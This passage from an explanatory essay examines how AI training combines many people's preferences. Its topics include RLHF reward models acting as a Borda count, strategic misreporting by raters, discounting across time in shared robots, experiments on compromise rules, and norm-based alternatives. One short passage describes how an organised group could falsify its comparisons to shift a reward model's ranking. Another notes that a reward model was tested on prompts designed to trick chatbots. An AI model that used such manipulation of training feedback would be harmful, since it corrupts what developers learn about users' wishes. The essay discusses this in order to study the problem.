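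The linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. For two members the reason is short. A linear pool amounts to choosing one member at random and using that member's distribution, so Ann gains only if she prefers Ben's distribution to her own, and Ben gains only if he prefers hers. If we add Ann's change from such a swap to Ben's, each outcome contributes

(p₂ − p₁) × (log p₁ − log p₂)

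where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities Ann and Ben give it. The two brackets always have opposite signs unless p₁ and p₂ are equal, so the total is negative and at least one of them must lose.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a member's gain. It equals the fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, from the member's own distribution to the pool, minus a measure of how far the pool has moved from the member's distribution. In the example, entropy falls by 0.155 and the second measure is 0.128, so the gain is about 0.026. Members therefore gain only if the pool is less spread out than their own distribution.

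The paper proves that some agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one of them loses under any positive weights they choose. It also proves that an agent can gain from joining a coalition while one of the agent's own parts loses, much as a government might sign a treaty that is bad for some of its citizens. But if a pool does benefit all its members, any pool close enough to it can also be divided into members who all gain.

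These results concern a setting very different from Dai's mergers. A single distribution represents both what someone expects and what they want, so it can't describe a person who expects to lose a duel but wants to win it. The measure of gain is also peculiar. Ann would score even higher, at −0.236, if the hall were certain, yet acting alone she gives it a probability of only 0.79. An agent that maximised its expected utility would choose the hall every time. Lee and colleagues present their theory as an idealised baseline and don't claim that its members correspond to identifiable parts of any trained model.

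## AI systems trained on the judgements of many people, 2023 to 2026

Developers of language models already turn many people's preferences into one utility function through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually without choosing a rule for combining them. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model that gives each reply a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies while staying fairly close to its original behaviour.

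The usual reward model treats all the raters' choices as if they came from one slightly inconsistent person. It predicts that a rater will prefer a reply with score a to one with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. When raters want different things, no such person exists. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user", whom the language model is then trained to please.

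### The voting rule in the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model of this kind ranks replies by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies.

Suppose ten raters judge three replies to someone who asks what a town should build. Reply A recommends a library, reply B recommends a pool, and reply C is a clumsier version of B. Six raters prefer A to both B and C, four prefer both B and C to A, and nine prefer B to C.

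| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (library) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B (pool) | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 0.15 |
| C (pool, clumsy) | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | −1.03 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 54% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. B's single score has to account for both its large win over C and its loss to A.

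Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the model's scores and the Borda counts put the replies in the same order. At the best fit, the average share of wins that the model predicts for a reply equals the share the reply actually received, because otherwise moving its score up or down would improve the fit. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted average, and therefore a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each reply any score.

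If the raters had never seen C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Adding a bad paraphrase of one answer changed the group's choice between the original two. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but somebody must then decide what counts as close. The ranking can also depend on how often each reply appears. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one reply's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. The example uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

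Developers can also change the voting rule when they prepare the data. Many replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice to remove what they regard as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every objective for learning from preferences defines some collective decision rule.

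Voters can also gain by lying under the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If two of the library's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 55% and A wins. A paid rater who sees a few random pairs would struggle to do this, but an organised group of users might manage it.

### Votes that leave out how much people care

Adding up utilities, as Harsanyi's group does, requires knowing how strongly each member prefers one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning them raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of raters vote against it. Siththaranjan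 and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

They therefore propose estimating a range of scores for each reply, so that disagreement among the raters stays visible. They tested this on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One of their models did so for 13.4% when it judged each reply by nearly the worst score in its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Judging replies this way is close to the worst-case rule for groups with several probability functions, applied to values instead of beliefs. It has a similar drawback, because a small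 minority's strong objection can give a low score to a reply that everyone else likes.

Comparisons give some information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another if people choose less reliably when they care less. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number β for how reliably they choose. At β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the highest possible average utility at this β. The guarantee gets worse as β rises, because people who always pick what they prefer give no sign of how much they prefer it.

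For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method can guarantee, and it can be exponentially worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

The best guarantee comes from a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. It looks for a way of answering, possibly a random one, that would get at least half the votes on average against any other way of answering. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies this with a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the town example, it always gives reply A. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would choose among the three at random. Because those majority preferences form a cycle, no utility function could represent them, so the group would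 not be a Bayesian agent.

Another remedy is to ask each rater for more comparisons. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The sum of utilities ranks them equally, and the product favours the first. But with one comparison from each rater, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons each are enough, under some conditions, to work out what kinds of rater there are and how many of each. A developer could then maximise the sum, the product or something else. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method, which learns a reward function for each rater as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones. The designers then choose a voting rule openly.

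### When all the raters agree

The Borda count always ranks one reply above another if every rater prefers the first. A real reward model might not, because it uses the same parameters for every reply and can't adjust each score separately. Suppose every rater likes three-page replies best, then four, then two, then one, and a very crude model is trained whose only input is a reply's length. The longer reply wins in five of the six possible pairs, so the model learns to reward length and ranks four pages above three, even though every rater prefers three.

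Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem of this kind for models that score replies by adding up weighted features. For a wide range of fitting methods, there is some set of raters and replies for which the model reverses a unanimous preference. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that suitable weights on the comparisons can prevent this. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity does not excuse the failure, because these raters agree about page length for the same reason.

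Other unanimous choices may deserve less respect, because what a rater chooses depends partly on what she believes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If she is wrong, training on her choice could send the car over the edge. In the paper's study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about a machine's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

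The reward model therefore learns a mixture of beliefs and values. This makes it closer to ex ante than to ex post aggregation, since each rater has already judged the options by her own beliefs. This suggests that raters' agreement can be spurious in Mongin's sense, though the study did not test this. Both groups in his bridge example would prefer a reply that recommends the bridge. The reward model would learn that this reply is good, but not that one group must be mistaken about what the bridge will do.

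This also makes it harder to learn from evidence. If a survey showed that the bridge would destroy the old way of life, a group with separate probabilities and utilities could conditionalise on the result and reconsider. A reward model has no separate probability to change, so the developer would probably have to ask the raters again.

Developers can reduce the problem by informing raters before they vote. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should have accurate beliefs about what the machine will be able to do after training. In their simulations, results were often worse when raters assumed it would act perfectly. Better-informed raters would also tend to disagree less about the facts.

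Some votes may express neither beliefs nor values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or made one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But if uncertain or less educated people answer less consistently, a developer who removes inconsistent raters to improve data quality also gives those people's views less weight.

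### Members who discount the future differently

Applying Harsanyi's theorem to decisions over time raises problems even when everyone has the same beliefs. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies groups whose members have different discount factors. A discount factor is the number that multiplies a benefit's value for each step of delay.

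His example combines two objectives, work and play, but we can assign them to two people who share a robot. Alice gets 0.5 from each day the robot plays and has a discount factor of 0.5. Bob gets 0.3 from each day it works and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot adds up their values, its plans score as follows:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
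| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The robot plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again and postpones the work. As a result, it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

The cause is that combining two discounters with different constant rates does not produce a constant rate. With equal weights, a benefit tomorrow has 0.70 of its value today, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. A benefit in two days has 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is 0.76 of its value tomorrow. A third day's delay multiplies the value by 0.81. So today the robot discounts a benefit by 24% for the wait from tomorrow until the day after. When tomorrow comes, it discounts the same wait by 30% and is less willing to wait than it had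 planned.

Pitis proves that this is unavoidable if members can have any discount factors, all of them have some influence, and the group judges its options without regard to the past. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the group's value for a plan is a weighted sum of its members' values. Delaying the plan by a day multiplies Alice's part by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.9. The group would stick to its plans only if delay shrank both parts by the same factor, which is impossible because Alice and Bob have different discount factors.

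He solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each day, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. On the second day Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Playing for another day before working then scores 2.68 and working immediately scores 2.70, so the robot starts work as planned. Critch's machine also keeps to its plan by changing its weights, but according to how well each principal predicted the evidence.

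This consistency puts Alice at a disadvantage. After ten days her weight is only 0.3% of Bob's, and the robot will serve Bob almost exclusively from then on. This results from a plan that gave them both what they wanted on the first day, but on the eleventh day Alice still cares more about the current day than about later ones. If later generations replace Alice and Bob, they inherit weights they never agreed to.

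Pitis suggests a compromise in which the robot gradually replaces its old weights with ones based on current preferences. He tests it on a version of the example in which, over ten days, the principals come to value only an occasional day of play. A robot that ignores its old weights plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. One that keeps 90% of its adjusted weights at each step plays once, works for fourteen days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The best possible plan by those standards is worth 3.200. In this example, a group agent can therefore give its later members a say without losing much of what its first members wanted.

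Pitis also defends shared probabilities. He notes that the bargain behind Critch's machine is worse for society when the machine has more information than its principals. A designer could instead apply the machine's probabilities to everyone's values, and Harsanyi's theorem would then apply again.

### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Garrabrant's case for multiplying utilities relies partly on examples that seem fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether other people share this intuition. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted advice on three proposals, each benefiting three equal-sized groups by different amounts. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. Participants had to choose the "best compromise".

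In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The sum favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, and the product favours the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201. In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants chose as follows:

| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
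|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, where area shows the sum | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| 3D chart, where volume shows the product | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| No chart | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

Random guessing would have given each proposal about 33%. The product did well even when participants saw only the chart designed to favour the sum. It also beat a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group. Against a version of the sum that penalises inequality, it won at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed.

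These results support the product less than they seem to. Participants saw dollars and days rather than utilities. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a utilitarian may also prefer $51 for everyone. The outcomes were certain, so nobody had to choose between a lottery and its prizes. A Bayesian group that adds up logarithms of money would rank these proposals exactly as the product does. Asking for a "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept.

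Moore and colleagues put the same questions to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The strongest model, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, favoured the product even more than people did. But when the same proposal was best under both rules, GPT-4 chose it significantly more often than chance in only one of the four conditions. People did so in all four, choosing it in 100 of 132 answers when they had both charts. With a wider range of numbers, GPT-4 did better than chance in every condition. Smaller models' answers were closer to chance. The experiment gives little reason to let a model of that generation choose a compromise for people, and it is weak evidence about newer models.

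### Norms as an alternative to adding up preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI serving many people should not maximise their combined preferences, whatever the rule for combining them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which they can't measure on a common scale. People's reported preferences, once combined, may therefore not match their welfare or what anyone should find acceptable. They add that maximising combined preferences is computationally intractable and gives people an incentive to misreport them.

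They also think that current methods confuse two kinds of judgement. A rater who marks one reply as less harmful is applying a standard of harm, and she might still prefer to receive the other. When a developer treats her answer as a preference and adds it to other people's answers, the total doesn't measure what anybody wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. They deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, so they see no need for one utility function for everything. Their proposal removes much of the difficulty that Mongin's theorem creates, because a society with many limited systems doesn't need one probability function and one utility function for all its decisions. But negotiators still need a way to settle their disagreements, and those who would do well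 without an agreement can demand better terms, as Dai's merging AIs could.

In a talk, *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argued that people cooperate by coordinating on shared judgements about which behaviour is acceptable. Conversations, elders, courts and legislatures produce these judgements and revise them as circumstances change. In her view, these institutions do more than add up preferences, because they have procedures for hearing arguments and resolving disputes, and because they shape what people prefer.

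Hadfield therefore wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out its rules. For example, someone who joined a group of hunter-gatherers could learn by watching that everyone in camp gets to eat, including those who found no food that day. Her laboratory is studying whether AI agents learn a group's rules better if they pay special attention to what its members punish. She described this as work in progress and gave few results.

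She makes a similar objection to constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. A phrase like "due process" is too general to settle a case without courts to interpret it, so she thinks a document alone can't supply a society's norms.

Defenders of aggregation can agree with her about documents and draw the opposite conclusion. Halpern and colleagues observe that an AI's constitution is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still decide what to do when the principles conflict. They think disagreement makes some form of aggregation unavoidable, and that social choice theory has the advantage of making the rule explicit, so that people can compare it with others. This means that appealing to norms won't settle a case in which people disagree about the norms, though it doesn't follow that institutions are only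 voting rules.

Norms can be useful when people's beliefs conflict. A society that forbids duels can stop the two gentlemen without first deciding who is likely to win or how to compare their utilities. But in a society that valued duelling, an AI that learnt norms from what people punished might have learnt that a man who refuses a challenge deserves disgrace. Criticising that norm requires asking how it affects the people who live under it, which again raises the questions of whose interests count and whose beliefs to use.
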